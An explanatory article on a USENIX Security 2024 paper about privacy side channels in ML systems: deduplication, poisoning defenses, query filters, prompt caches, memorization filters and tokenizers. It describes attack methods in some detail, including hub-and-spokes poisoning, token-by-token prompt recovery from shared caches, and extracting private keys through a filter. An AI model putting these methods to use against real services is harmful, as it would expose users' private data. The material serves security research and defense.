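# "Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems" (Debenedetti et al., USENIX Security 2024)

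## What is a privacy side channel, and what does the paper claim?

Machine-learning models are trained on data that often comes from people, such as medical scans, private messages, and source code with a password left in it. A trained model can retain traces of individual examples, so privacy researchers study how much of the training data an outsider could recover by using the model. They usually study a *standalone* model, meaning the trained model by itself. The model is trained on a fixed dataset, and the analysis covers only what an attacker can learn by sending it inputs and reading its outputs.

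Companies rarely deploy a model on its own. An engineer usually removes duplicate records before training. For a language model, a program called a tokenizer splits the input text into units. Other programs check the output for copied text or reject queries that look like part of an attack. In *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2024) argue that these components can leak private data even when the model itself is well protected, because the components also depend on private data. Some of the worst leaks they describe come from components that engineers install to improve privacy.

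The paper has eight authors. Edoardo Debenedetti and Florian Tramèr work at ETH Zurich, Giorgio Severi at Northeastern University, and Eric Wallace at UC Berkeley. Nicholas Carlini, Christopher Choquette-Choo, Matthew Jagielski and Milad Nasr work at Google DeepMind. They posted the paper in September 2023, revised it in July 2024 and presented it at the USENIX Security Symposium in Philadelphia in August 2024. They attacked systems from that period or earlier, such as small image classifiers, GPT-2 and an early version of GitHub Copilot.

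### Membership inference

Most of the attacks build on membership inference, which means deciding whether a given record was in the training data. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien et al., 2021) defines it as a game. A challenger draws a dataset, trains a model on it and flips a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, the challenger picks a record from the training set. If it lands tails, the challenger picks a fresh record from the same source. The attacker receives the record, queries the model and guesses whether the record was in the training set. An attacker who ignores the model wins half the time.

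The harm from revealing membership depends on the dataset. If a hospital trained the model only on patients with one disease, anyone who learns that a person's record was in the training data also learns that person's diagnosis. An attacker can also use a reliable membership test to extract hidden text by guessing the next piece, testing the guess and continuing from there.

Average accuracy is a poor measure of an attack's harm, though. Carlini and colleagues compare two imaginary attacks. One identifies a known 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses at random on everyone else. The other is right 50.05% of the time on any user. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is useful to an attacker. Carlini and colleagues therefore recommend reporting the true-positive rate (the share of members an attack correctly identifies) at a low false-positive rate (the share of non-members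 it wrongly labels as members).

The false-positive rate has to be very low because non-members usually far outnumber members. Suppose an attacker tests 10,000 non-members and 100 members, and correctly identifies five of the members. At a false-positive rate of 0.01%, the attacker also mislabels about one non-member as a member, so about five of the six positive results are correct. A rate of 1% would produce about 100 false positives, leaving only five correct results out of about 105.

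It is usually easier to show that a record was not in a model's training set than to show that it was. The simplest membership attack uses the model's loss, which measures how badly the model predicts a record. Training lowers the loss on the training set, so the attack labels low-loss records as members. Carlini and colleagues tried this on an image classifier trained on half of CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures. The attack was right 60% of the time overall. On the 1% of pictures with the lowest loss, which it rates most likely to be members, it was right only 48% of the time, worse than guessing at random. On the 1% with the highest loss, it was right every time. A picture can have a low loss because the model trained on it or because it is easy to classify. A high loss is stronger evidence that the model did not train on the picture, because otherwise it would probably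 have learned to predict it.

So the loss attack is good at identifying text that was not in the training set, but useless for identifying text that was. Components around a model often give even clearer evidence of non-membership. If a filter blocks every text in the training set, any text that gets through was not in it. Much of the ingenuity in the side-channel attacks goes into turning this certain evidence of non-membership into a usable test for membership.

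Several of those attacks use LiRA, the likelihood ratio attack from the same 2021 paper, as their baseline. The attacker trains many "shadow" models, some with the target record and some without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's losses on that record. If the real model's loss fits the first group's curve better, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data. This method accounts for some records being easier to predict than others, and at low false-positive rates LiRA succeeded about ten times as often as earlier attacks.

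### Differential privacy

An attack that fails proves little, since a better one may come along. Differential privacy (DP) offers something firmer: a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the distribution of an algorithm's outputs. Abadi, McMahan and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy*, use the following form. Let D and D′ be any two datasets that differ in one record. A randomized algorithm M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible outputs,

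Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The privacy budget is written ε, and a smaller ε means more privacy. At ε = 1, one record can make an outcome at most about 2.7 times as likely, plus an allowance δ for rare failures of that bound. Abadi and colleagues advise keeping δ below one divided by the number of records.

The inequality also caps membership inference. *An information theorist's tour of differential privacy* (2025) restates it as a trade-off between an attacker's false alarms and missed detections, and a little rearranging gives

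true-positive rate ≤ e^ε × false-positive rate + δ.

With ε = 1, δ = 0.00001 and a false-positive rate of 0.01%, no attack can find more than about 0.03% of members. At ε = 6, the limit is about 4%. If an attack reliably exceeds the limit, the stated ε does not hold for the system under attack.

The standard way to train a neural network under such a limit is DP-SGD. At each step, the algorithm computes a separate gradient (the direction in which an example would move the model's parameters) for every example in a random batch. It shrinks any gradient longer than a fixed bound, then adds random noise scaled to that bound. An accounting procedure tracks the total privacy loss.

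The bound limits *sensitivity*, the most that a step's output can change when one input record changes. If the real sensitivity is larger than the value used in the proof, the noise is too small and the stated ε is wrong. The proof starts from the dataset DP-SGD receives, so it does not account for how the rest of the system processed the data before that point.

*VaultGemma* (Sinha, Mesnard et al., 2025) illustrates the scope of such a guarantee. It describes a Google language model with one billion parameters, trained from the start with DP-SGD to ε ≤ 2.0. The guarantee protects sequences of 1,024 tokens, counted after the pipeline has sampled documents and packed them together. The team used a tokenizer that it calls non-private and the same data filtering as for an earlier model, Gemma 2. The guarantee is valid for the training run, but applying it to the whole pipeline requires a further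 assumption. Debenedetti et al. show that this assumption can fail, because deduplicating data before DP-SGD can invalidate the guarantee for the data as originally collected.

### The definition and its edges

In this paper, a privacy side channel is a system component that lets an attacker learn much more about private data than the model alone would reveal. A system component is any step outside the model that changes its training data, inputs, outputs or accepted queries. If the model alone already leaks a lot, a component that leaks only a little more would not qualify.

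Deduplication can leak private information because whether one person's data is kept can depend on someone else's. Suppose Bob submits a near copy of Alice's photograph to a training set. If Alice's photograph is also there, deduplication may remove Bob's copy. If it isn't, Bob's copy stays and the model trains on it. Bob can then test the model on his own copy to infer whether Alice's photograph was in the set. DP-SGD limits how much each remaining record affects the model, but it doesn't limit how Alice's photograph affects which records remain, because deduplication happens before training.

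Debenedetti and colleagues sort the components into four types. The first includes defenses against *poisoning*, in which an attacker inserts chosen records into someone else's training data.

| Component type | Example | What an attacker may learn |
|---|---|---|
| Training-data filtering | Deduplication, poisoning defenses | Whether a record or participant was in the training |
| Input preprocessing | A tokenizer with a limit on input length | The tokenizer's vocabulary, built from training text |
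| Output post-processing | A memorization filter, which blocks training text | Whether a text is in the training data, then the text itself |
| Query filtering | A detector that compares queries across users | What other users have submitted |

Query filtering differs from the other side channels because the filter creates a leak that the standalone model did not have. A model that does not update on its queries contains no information about what other users asked.

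Changes to the training algorithm fall outside the definition. Adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately distorted inputs, can make membership inference easier, but an ordinary audit of the standalone model can detect this because the effect is in the model's parameters. Power and timing measurements, which are what most security engineers mean by "side channel", also fall outside the definition. An attacker can use these measurements from a chip to work out the structure of the network it runs, whereas the attacks in this paper need only the system's ordinary answers.

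The definition's border is a bit blurry in at least one place. Hosted language models often cache the opening of a prompt so later requests with the same opening run faster. *From Models to Services* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security in hosted language models, describes attacks that use this speed difference to guess another customer's prompt token by token. An audit it cites tested 17 commercial providers in the second half of 2024 and detected prompt caching at eight, seven of which shared the cache across users. The definition excludes this attack because it relies on timing, but its cause is very close to that of the query filter attack, since one user's data alters how the system treats another's.

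An older example from security is an attack Serge Vaudenay published in 2002, which used a server's error messages to decrypt intercepted messages. Some protocols pad a message to fill fixed-length blocks before encrypting it, and some servers returned an error if the padding was wrong after decryption. An attacker could alter an intercepted ciphertext, send it to the server and see whether it returned an error. By repeating this enough times, the attacker could recover the message byte by byte. The attack didn't break the cipher, so a security proof for the cipher alone would not have ruled it out.

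Cloud storage is an even closer match because deduplication itself causes the leak. To save space and bandwidth, a service may keep one copy of a file that many customers own, and skip the upload when it already has the file. A customer who sees that the upload was skipped learns that the service already had the file.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker is usually an ordinary user with black-box access, who can submit inputs and read outputs but cannot inspect the model's parameters. The attacker knows which components the system uses, but not always their exact settings. Testing for a record also requires having that record or a close match, and extracting a document requires a fragment to start from.

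Only the attacks on training-data filtering require poisoning. For these, the attacker must add records to the training set or, in federated learning (where many devices train a shared model without pooling their data), participate as one of the devices. Attacks on the other three component types need only queries.

Whether it is fair to assume that an attacker can poison the training data depends on where the data comes from. The assumption seems modest for data from the open web, since Zhou and colleagues mention attackers who could buy expired domains that a dataset's index still points to. It is a much bigger assumption for a hospital archive that no outsider can write to. But objecting to poisoning does not defend DP guarantees. Abadi and colleagues allow for an adversary who controls some or even all of the other training records, so a correct guarantee has to hold even when those records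 are poisoned.

### If language models leak little on their own

Mireshghallah and Li (2025), in *Position: Privacy Is Not Just Memorization!*, argue that the field has paid too much attention to training-data leakage, at least for pretraining, the first and largest phase of a language model's training. Membership inference and extraction have had limited success there because the corpora are enormous and the model makes few passes over them. Mireshghallah and Li do see a real risk in fine-tuning, where a developer trains the model further on a smaller dataset with more passes. *Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction between pretraining and fine-tuning.

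Newer measurements mostly support them on pretraining. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, scaled the LiRA attack up to models with a billion parameters. The attack could succeed, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. AUC is the chance that an attack ranks a random member above a random non-member, so guessing scores 0.5. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *OLMo-Detect*, ran 18 attacks on OLMo 2, a family of language models with public training data. The best attack that needed no labeled examples averaged 0.68 across training stages and 0.59 on pretraining data.

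The cleanest test is probably by Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They re-ran a late, 50-billion-token stage of OLMo 2's training and inserted one document from each of 7,814 matched pairs, choosing by coin flip. They compared the resulting model with the publicly released one, which had seen the same data in the same order apart from the substitutions. Even with this reference, which is better than any a real attacker would have, the main attack caught only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate when the documents were new and the model saw them once. A refined score caught 8.8%. If one document in a hundred were a member, the main attack would correctly flag about four documents for every 99 it flagged wrongly. The attack caught more members when documents were repeated, and for research papers it began to catch most of them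 somewhere between four and eight exposures.

These numbers all come from attacks through the model alone, so the side-channel claim matters more when they are low. A memorization filter needs a record of the training text to block it, whether or not the model has memorized that text. Debenedetti and colleagues used such a filter to extract simulated private keys from systems whose models had never memorized them. A developer who audited only the model could find membership inference close to chance and wrongly conclude that the product doesn't leak its training data.

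The near-perfect membership inference results for deduplication come from small image classifiers with poisoned training sets, so they don't show how often someone could identify documents in a language model's pretraining corpus. The paper's evidence about language models comes mainly from its experiments on filters.

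## How can removing duplicates or spotting attackers reveal whose data is present?

Deduplication, poisoning defenses and some query filters compare one person's data with another's. What happens to one record then depends on which others are present, so an attacker who supplied a record can learn about the rest.

Deduplication is the most common case. Web scrapes contain many repeated pages and pictures, and models memorize repeated items more readily, so the developers of models such as Gopher, LLaMA 2 and DALL-E 2 removed duplicates before training. Developers can remove only exact copies, or also remove approximate ones, which are records whose similarity reaches a chosen threshold. They can then keep one record from each group of duplicates or delete the whole group. Deleting the whole group discards more data but is simpler to program, and Debenedetti and colleagues note that developers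 have used both methods.

### Testing for a missing copy

The simplest attack inserts one record. Suppose an attacker wants to know whether a certain photograph of a cat is in a classifier's training set. The attacker contributes the same photograph labeled "truck". The deduplication program ignores labels, so it treats the two photographs as duplicates if the original is in the set. Under a delete-all rule, it then removes both. If the original isn't in the set, the mislabeled copy stays and the model trains on it.

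After training, the attacker submits the photograph and checks the model's confidence in "truck". A model would rarely classify this cat as a truck unless it had trained on the false label. Low confidence therefore suggests that the copy was deleted because the original was in the dataset. The attacker can thus test whether the copy is absent, which is easier than testing directly whether the original is present.

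Under delete-all, the model never trains on the target photograph, but the attack still detects it. *Data Lineage Inference* (2024) examines the same risk in dataset pruning, where a developer collects records and leaves some out of training.

Keep-one deduplication weakens the attack. If the target is present, the program randomly keeps either the target or the mislabeled copy, so half the time the copy survives and the attacker fails to detect the target.

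### Hub and spokes

Adding more identical copies doesn't help, because the program removes the extras whether or not the target is present. If deduplication is approximate, the attacker can avoid this by using several images that each resemble the target closely enough to count as its duplicates, but don't resemble one another that closely.

Debenedetti and colleagues attacked imagededup, a popular open-source program. It uses a neural network to turn each picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, then measures the cosine similarity between embeddings. For embeddings with norm 1, this is their dot product. The program treats two pictures as duplicates if their similarity is at least a threshold α, 0.9 by default.

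Rotate the coordinates so that the target's embedding is (1, 0, 0, …, 0). The attacker then aims to give inserted image number i the embedding

e_i = (α, 0, …, 0, √(1 − α²), 0, …, 0),

with the second nonzero number in a different position for each image. Each embedding has length 1, because α² + (1 − α²) = 1. Its dot product with the target is α. The dot product of any two inserted images is α × α, since their other nonzero numbers never line up. At α = 0.9, every inserted image is 0.9 similar to the target but only 0.81 similar to the others. The target is the hub of a wheel, and the inserted images are the ends of the spokes.

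If the target is absent, the program finds no duplicates among the inserted images and keeps them all. If the target is present, it links the inserted images into one group, and the program keeps at most one of them. With eight inserted images, the attacker only has to determine whether the program kept all eight or at most one.

The attacker still needs pictures with these embeddings. Debenedetti and colleagues made such pictures by adjusting pixels over 1,000 steps of gradient descent. They also put a small checkerboard in the corner of each picture, which helps the model memorize the false label and makes the attack noticeably stronger.

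### The CIFAR-10 experiment

The team picked 250 target pictures from CIFAR-10 and made between one and eight exact or near copies of each. Each training set contained a random half of CIFAR-10 plus the copies. To detect missing copies, the attacker adapted LiRA, the shadow-model attack, to use the model's confidence in the false labels.

The experiment had two baselines. Ordinary LiRA tests the target itself and inserts nothing. Truth Serum, a 2022 attack by Tramèr, Shokri and colleagues, inserts mislabeled copies of the target to make the model more sensitive to it, then tests whether the model trained on the correctly labeled original. The table gives the share of members that each attack found at a false-positive rate of 0.01%.

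| Deduplication | LiRA | Truth Serum | Side-channel attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6% | 6.3% (8 copies) | Not applicable |
| Delete all, exact or approximate | 2.7% | 79.3% (1 copy) | 98.0% (1 copy) |
| Exact, keep one | 2.7% | 31.8% (1 copy) | 40.9% (1 copy) |
| Approximate, keep one | 2.9% | 0.0% (several copies) | 90.4% (8 near copies) |

Most of the jump under delete-all comes from deduplication itself. Truth Serum was not designed to exploit duplicate removal, yet its success rate rises from 6.3% to 79.3%, probably because the mislabeled copy's survival now depends entirely on whether the target is present. Testing the copy instead of the original accounts for the rest of the jump. The 40.9% for exact keep-one is not far below the ceiling of about 50% that results from choosing the surviving copy at random. Truth Serum scores zero in the last row because its several identical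 copies cause one another to be removed. With a single copy, it does as well there as under exact keep-one.

Under approximate deduplication, the inserted images disappear if the training set contains the target, but another picture very close to the target could also remove them, so a positive result doesn't prove that the target itself is present. Ordinary membership inference has this problem too. In *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models on news articles republished with small changes. When an article was absent but a near copy was present, a LiRA test set to a 1% false-positive rate wrongly classified the article as a member 99.7% of the time. Exact deduplication gives the attacker firmer evidence, because only an identical picture can trigger it.

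### When the attacker doesn't know the settings

An attacker who doesn't know the deduplication method can insert one exact, mislabeled copy of the target example into the training data. This is the best available attack in three of the four deduplication variants. In the fourth, approximate keep-one, it still finds about 41% of members.

The hub-and-spokes attack needs a reasonable guess at the threshold. In theory it works whenever

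α_guess² < α_real ≤ α_guess.

A guess of 0.9 therefore works only if the real threshold is above 0.81 and no higher than 0.9. If the threshold is above 0.9, the inserted images don't count as duplicates of the target, so they stay in the dataset even when the target is present. If it is 0.81 or lower, they count as duplicates of each other, so deduplication removes them even when the target is absent.

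The images match their intended embeddings only roughly, so Debenedetti and colleagues also tested how far off the attacker's guess of the threshold could be. With a guess up to 2% off in either direction, about six of the eight images survived when the target was absent and one when it was present. They conclude that randomizing the threshold slightly would not stop the attack. They also think a developer is unlikely to set the threshold below 0.8, since the program would then remove too many images that aren't duplicates. If a developer reuses the same settings for several training sets, the attacker can also learn the threshold by planting pairs of dummy images at different similarities and seeing which pairs lose an image, then use it against the next training run.

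### Inferring a hidden word

The same idea could reveal part of a text. Language-model developers often delete any run of k tokens that appears in more than one document. Suppose the attacker knows the wording of a medical form but not the one-word diagnosis a patient entered. For each possible diagnosis, the attacker plants k strings. Each string contains a different k-token stretch of the form with that diagnosis filled in, between a unique opening A and a unique ending B.

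Take k = 3 and a form that reads "patient has ___ since May". For the guess "asthma", the planted strings would be:

- A patient has asthma B
- A has asthma since B
- A asthma since May B

No two of these strings share a three-word run, so they don't trigger deduplication among themselves. But if the real form contains "asthma", the middle of every string matches it, and the program cuts out each middle, leaving "A B". The model then trains on "A B" several times, and the attacker can detect this from an unusually low loss on that phrase. If the guess is wrong, A and B never appear side by side.

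Debenedetti and colleagues give no measurements for this attack. The attacker must plant k strings for each possible answer, so with 50-token runs and ten possible diagnoses, all 500 strings would have to reach the training set.

### Why the advice is still to deduplicate

Despite this side channel, Debenedetti and colleagues argue for continuing to remove duplicates. An attacker can exploit the side channel only by planting records for a particular target, whereas repeated records leak more to anyone who queries the model. Duplicates also undermine differential privacy, since a guarantee for one record weakens quickly when the same record appears many times.

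Later evidence supports this advice for repeated documents but suggests that deduplication does little to protect the average document. *AttenMIA* (2026), a membership attack that uses a language model's attention patterns, did almost equally well on models trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and on models trained on a deduplicated version. The AUC typically differed by at most 0.03. But most documents in a corpus aren't heavily duplicated, so an average over the corpus would hide much of the benefit for those that are. Banaei and colleagues provide better evidence of that benefit, since they found that repeated exposure makes a document much easier to detect.

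Removing duplicates is only one way that private data can influence which records a model trains on. Wahdany, Jagielski and colleagues (2026), in *Curation Leaks*, studied developers who never train on their private data but use it to choose useful public data. One common method scores each public picture by its similarity to the closest private picture, then trains the model on the highest-scoring ones. As in the attack on deduplication, an attacker can add a few crafted pictures to the public pool, each designed so that its score depends heavily on one private picture, and then test whether the model trained on them. Scoring methods that average over all the private records leaked less, except when the private set was small, which is likely in fields such as medicine. Differentially private versions of the selection step reduced the leak.

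### A protocol that hides the records but not the result

In federated learning, finding duplicates across the participants (called clients) without exposing their data requires cryptography. *Deduplication-while-Training* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol for this. A key server helps each client turn its records into scrambled tags without seeing the records. Identical records produce identical tags, so a second server can find duplicates by comparing tags, without reading the records. It also keeps a list of which clients own each record.

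This protects only the contents. The first client to claim a record receives the instruction TRAIN, and any other client with the same record receives DEDUP. A client told DEDUP therefore learns that another participant has that record. An attacker who joins late could check for someone's medical record by computing its tag, submitting it and reading the reply, without testing the model. This doesn't contradict the security claims of Wang and colleagues, who assume that clients are honest and leave attacks by malicious ones out of scope. They suggest that proofs of data possession could deter some dishonest clients, but these wouldn't stop an attacker who already has the record and only wants to know whether another participant does.

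### Defenses against poisoning

Poisoned records often resemble each other, so some defenses look for suspicious similarity. FoolsGold does this in federated learning to stop Sybil attacks, in which one person poses as many clients. The server adds up each client's past model updates, compares the totals and reduces the influence of clients whose totals are too similar.

An attacker can use this to find out whether a particular client is participating. The attacker joins with data similar to the target's, such as public photographs of the same person. If the target is present, FoolsGold treats the two as colluding attackers and reduces the influence of both, so the model's performance on the attacker's data does not improve. If the target is absent, the model learns from that data normally.

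Debenedetti and colleagues tried this with five clients, each with 90 face photographs, mostly of one person. The attacker joined at round 20 with 50 other photographs of the target's main subject. By comparing the loss over the 15 rounds before and after joining, the attacker was right 85% of the time. Without the side channel, an attacker was right 67.5% of the time, even with a decision threshold taken from the experiment's own runs.

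The experiment is small, with two target people and ten repeats of each setup. If each percentage covers 40 trials (two people, present or absent, ten repeats), the gap is seven trials. Five clients with clearly different data are also an easy case, because in a larger group another client might resemble the attacker by chance.

That sort of accidental resemblance weakened the attack on activation clustering. This defense groups training examples by their internal representations in a first version of the model and removes groups smaller than a threshold, on the assumption that a poisoner can add only a few similar examples. The attacker inserts one fewer copy of the target than the threshold, so that the target, if present, brings the group up to the threshold and prevents its removal.

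With a threshold of 11 and ten inserted copies of each of 50 targets, a group of fewer than 11 always meant that the target was absent. A group of 11 or more was weaker evidence that the target was present, because unrelated pictures sometimes landed in the group, and only 70.0% of positive results were correct. Targets were present about half the time and the test never missed one, so it must have flagged roughly 43% of the absent targets too. The test used the group sizes directly, which a real attacker would have to infer from the trained model.

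### Filters that compare everyone's queries

Query filters can reveal what people submit to a trained model. To find a small change that makes a classifier mislabel a picture, an attacker usually sends many slightly different versions of the picture. Blacklight, a defense from 2022, stores a fuzzy fingerprint of every query from every user and rejects any new query that closely matches an old one.

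So anyone can submit a picture to check whether the system has already received it. A rejection means that someone sent the same picture or a very similar one. Debenedetti and colleagues sent Blacklight 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures as ordinary user queries, then ran the attack on those pictures and 1,000 others. The attack made no errors.

The attack works because the filter behaves as intended, but the attacker must already have the picture, and a rejection doesn't identify the earlier sender. The attacker can also test each picture cleanly only once, because their own query enters the history. On a busy service, many users might send similar pictures, which would make a match less informative.

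Keeping a separate history for each user would close the leak, but an attacker could then spread queries across many accounts. Blacklight pools everyone's queries to prevent that. In a footnote, Debenedetti and colleagues suggest, but don't test, rejecting a query only after a random number of similar ones. This would probably help less than it seems to. Suppose the filter picks a number from one to ten and rejects a query once it has received that many similar ones. An attacker checking a picture that one other person has sent gets an immediate rejection only a tenth of the time. But a picture that nobody has sent is never rejected immediately, so an immediate rejection still proves that someone sent it. To remove that certainty, the filter would sometimes have to reject new, harmless queries.

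Other components can leak in the same way if they pool data across users. Some detectors look for model extraction, in which an attacker sends many queries to build a copy of a model. When the paper appeared, these detectors kept a separate history for each user, but they would leak if they combined those histories. Some detectors of AI-generated text store everything a language model writes and search those records for a match. Anyone who suspects that the model wrote a particular passage for somebody else can use such a detector to check, a risk that the 2023 proposal for these detectors acknowledged.

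### Shared prompt caches

Researchers have since found the most practical leaks between users in prompt caches, which providers use to save money rather than to stop attackers. *I Know What You Asked* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack on SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. SGLang answers waiting requests sooner if more of their opening text is already in the cache. The attacker uses a second language model to generate likely guesses for the next token of someone's prompt, sends several of them, sees which one moves ahead in the queue, and repeats this for the following token.

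With no prior knowledge, the attack recovered all or part of 95% of prompts, and on average 81% of the text. When the attacker knew a prompt's template and wanted only the details the user had filled in, success rose to 99%. In one case, 60 requests revealed a user's gender, age, weight and height.

These rates come from tests in which one simulated user sent prompts to a server with a single graphics processor. In a separate test, the attack recovered much less text once there were more than about 200 users, even though together they sent less than one request per second, because new requests pushed old ones out of the cache. Heavy use also makes attacks that measure response times less accurate. Abu Bakar (2026), in *Characterizing Contention-Induced Reliability Collapse in KV-Cache Timing Side Channels*, measured an AUC of 0.65 for detecting cached text on a live server with its normal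 traffic. The AUC fell to 0.53, close to guessing, when extra requests overlapped with about 61% of the test.

Providers have reduced cache sharing. At least five commercial providers made changes after hearing the results of the 2024 audit by Gu, Li and colleagues, published in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025). OpenAI now separates caches by organization, and Anthropic's own service separates them by workspace, a subdivision of an organization.

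Companies that resell access can undo this separation. A relay such as OpenRouter often forwards many customers' requests through one account, so the provider treats them as one customer. In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) found that one OpenRouter account could detect another's cached prompts on 12 of the 28 model listings they tested. They didn't need to measure response times, because the service reports how many input tokens came from the cache. The attack uses only the system's ordinary answers, which brings it much closer to Debenedetti and colleagues' definition of a side channel. Recovering unknown text was harder, and Sun and colleagues managed it on one route, for eight tokens of a text they had planted themselves.

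Unlike Blacklight, a cache can work without comparing users, so a provider can give each user a separate one. *Selective KV-Cache Sharing to Mitigate Timing Side-Channels in LLM Inference* (2025) reports that doing so lengthened the wait for the first token by 8% to 39% on a model with 70 billion parameters. Sun and colleagues propose sharing only the public opening of a prompt, such as a coding tool's standard instructions, and keeping the rest separate for each customer. They estimate that this would raise costs by 1.7% to 2.5%.

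## How can tokenizers and memorization filters reveal the text they were built from?

Memorization filters and tokenizers can leak training text through ordinary queries. The attacker guesses something about the hidden data, then sends a query that could not produce a particular answer if the guess were right. If the system gives that answer, the attacker can rule out the guess. Debenedetti and colleagues compare this to impossible differential cryptanalysis, a codebreaking method that rules out guesses about a cipher's internal state in the same way.

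### Turning proof of absence into evidence of presence

Language models sometimes reproduce passages of their training text word for word. One way to stop this is memorization-free decoding. Before emitting a token, the system checks whether the token would complete a run of k tokens that occurs in the training data. If it would, the system emits the most likely token that wouldn't. To make the check fast, the system stores the runs in a Bloom filter, a compact table that occasionally reports a false match but never misses a run it holds.

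Any run of k tokens that the system outputs is therefore absent from the training data. But when the system does not output a passage, the attacker needs a way to tell whether the filter blocked it or the model just assigned higher probability to other words.

Some products let users turn the filter off. An attacker can do this and prompt the model with the beginning of the target text, varying where the prompt ends until the model continues with the text's next words. The attacker then turns the filter on and sends the same prompt. If the continuation changes, the filter blocked the original one, so the text was in the training data. Otherwise, it wasn't. Debenedetti and colleagues treat this as certain, but that requires a filter with no false matches and a model that always gives the same answer to the same prompt. The test is also inconclusive if the model never produces the right continuation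 with the filter off.

If the filter is always on, the attacker can make the right continuation overwhelmingly likely. To test for "ABCD", the attacker sends "ABCD ABCD ABC". Any capable model will continue the pattern with "D", so if "D" doesn't appear, the filter almost certainly blocked it. The attacker can put the target text in the prompt because the filter checks only the system's output. The model only has to copy a pattern, so the attack works even if the model hasn't memorized the text.

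### Dating Copilot's data

GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, had a filter that users could switch on or off. Debenedetti and colleagues used this filter to estimate when GitHub had collected the training data. They chose tqdm, a popular open-source project that changes often, and sampled commits (recorded changes to the code) that had added lines still present in the latest version. They then ran the membership test on each commit.

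For every sampled commit made after October 2021, Copilot could generate the code with the filter on, so the code was not in the filter's data. Results for earlier commits were noisier, with several false positives. The team didn't know how the filter worked and suspected that it also blocked approximate matches. The overall pattern shows a clear break in October 2021, but the test is less reliable for any single commit. Other OpenAI models of the time, such as text-davinci-003, had the same cutoff, which supports the estimate.

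Strictly, the test shows only the date of the text that the filter checks against. Debenedetti and colleagues took this text to be the training corpus, which is plausible for the version they attacked because the date matches OpenAI's cutoff. But GitHub now says that Copilot compares each suggestion, along with about 150 characters of surrounding code, to an index of all public repositories on GitHub.com. GitHub refreshes the index every few months and leaves out private repositories and code hosted elsewhere. It doesn't mention training data in its description, and an index refreshed this often could easily contain code newer than the model.

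A match today therefore shows that similar code was public on GitHub when the company last built the index, but not that the model trained on that code. Repeating the tqdm test would probably reveal that date.

This leaves much less to leak. According to GitHub, if a user allows suggestions that match public code, Copilot shows the matching file and any license it finds, so the user doesn't need an attack to learn about the match. Deleted code may be an exception, because the index can still contain files their owners have removed. In principle, someone could use a match to confirm that a deleted file, perhaps one containing a password, was once public.

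### Gemini's RECITATION code

Google's Gemini API, which developers use to build the model into their own products, makes its filter more visible by returning the code RECITATION when the filter stops a response. According to Google's *Troubleshooting guide*, this means that the output "may resemble certain data", which the guide doesn't specify, and developers should make their prompts as unique as possible.

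With an explicit code, an attacker would no longer have to work out whether the filter or the model was responsible for a missing passage. But the attacker would still need to know what the filter compares outputs with, and users' experiences suggest that a block is weak evidence about any particular document. In *finishReason*, a post on Google's developer forum, Daniel reported getting the code for contracts, leases and court reports that users of a legal assistant had uploaded. The error message mentioned a resemblance to "existing copyrighted works". Another developer reported in *Persistant issue with recitation Gemini API file search* that the same prompt consistently triggered the problem with their own files.

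Martin_Phee was processing public documents from the US Food and Drug Administration when the API began to block responses, according to the forum thread *RECITATION just started out the blue*. The API cited a patent application that Martin_Phee wasn't using. A reply attributed the RECITATION code to copyrighted sources in the model's training data, a stronger claim than Google's guide makes.

Legal documents share a lot of standard wording, so the filter may have matched a similar public text, and a block doesn't establish that Gemini trained on the user's document. Researchers have run into the filter while studying memorization, as in *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), where Gemini 2.5 Pro began to return empty responses partway through. But no published study seems to have measured how much information the code leaks.

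### Extracting keys that the model never saw

To extract unknown text, the attacker tests every possible next token after a known fragment and keeps the one that the filter blocks.

Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on OpenSSH private keys, the secret files people use to log in to remote computers. They took three GPT-Neo models, with 125 million to 2.7 billion parameters, and built a permanent filter that blocked every run of 20 tokens in the models' training data. They then added to the filter 1,000 private keys that the models had never trained on, so the models' parameters contained no trace of these keys.

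The attacker began with the standard header that marks an OpenSSH private key. The membership test classified more than 99.9% of candidate tokens correctly, but with over 10,000 candidates at each step, several wrong ones could still pass. The attacker therefore tried the more common tokens first and backtracked when no next token passed the test. The attack recovered about 90% of the keys, using about 340,000 queries per key on average.

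The attack recovered 90.3% of the keys with the smallest model and 89.8% with the largest. Larger models usually memorize more, so a leak from memorization would probably have grown with model size. This leak came entirely from the filter. Training the models with differential privacy would not have prevented it, because the filter checks the keys directly.

The setting is simulated, though. For the attack to work in practice, a developer would have to collect private keys by accident and then load them into the filter with the rest of the training data. An attacker can easily supply the starting fragment for a key, since the header is standard, but would already need part of the text to extract a private letter. A provider might well notice hundreds of thousands of repetitive queries.

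A developer could avoid the leak by filtering only against public text, as GitHub now does with Copilot. The filter would then contain nothing private, but it wouldn't stop the model from repeating private text it had memorized.

### How a tokenizer learns its vocabulary

A tokenizer keeps some of its training text, though much less than a filter does. Most language models use *byte-pair encoding* (BPE), which builds the vocabulary from a large sample of text. Starting with single bytes, the algorithm finds the two neighboring tokens that occur together most often, merges them into a new token and replaces the pair throughout the text. If the most common pair is "th" followed by "e", the algorithm adds "the" to the vocabulary. It repeats these steps until the vocabulary reaches a chosen size, now often 100,000 tokens or more. It also records the merges in order in a *merge list*, so that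 the tokenizer can apply them to new text.

A long, unusual string becomes a token only if it occurs many times in the tokenizer's training sample. GPT-2's vocabulary includes the Reddit usernames "SolidGoldMagikarp" and "TheNitromeFan". Those names were already public, but a tokenizer built from medical records or private messages could expose strings that weren't.

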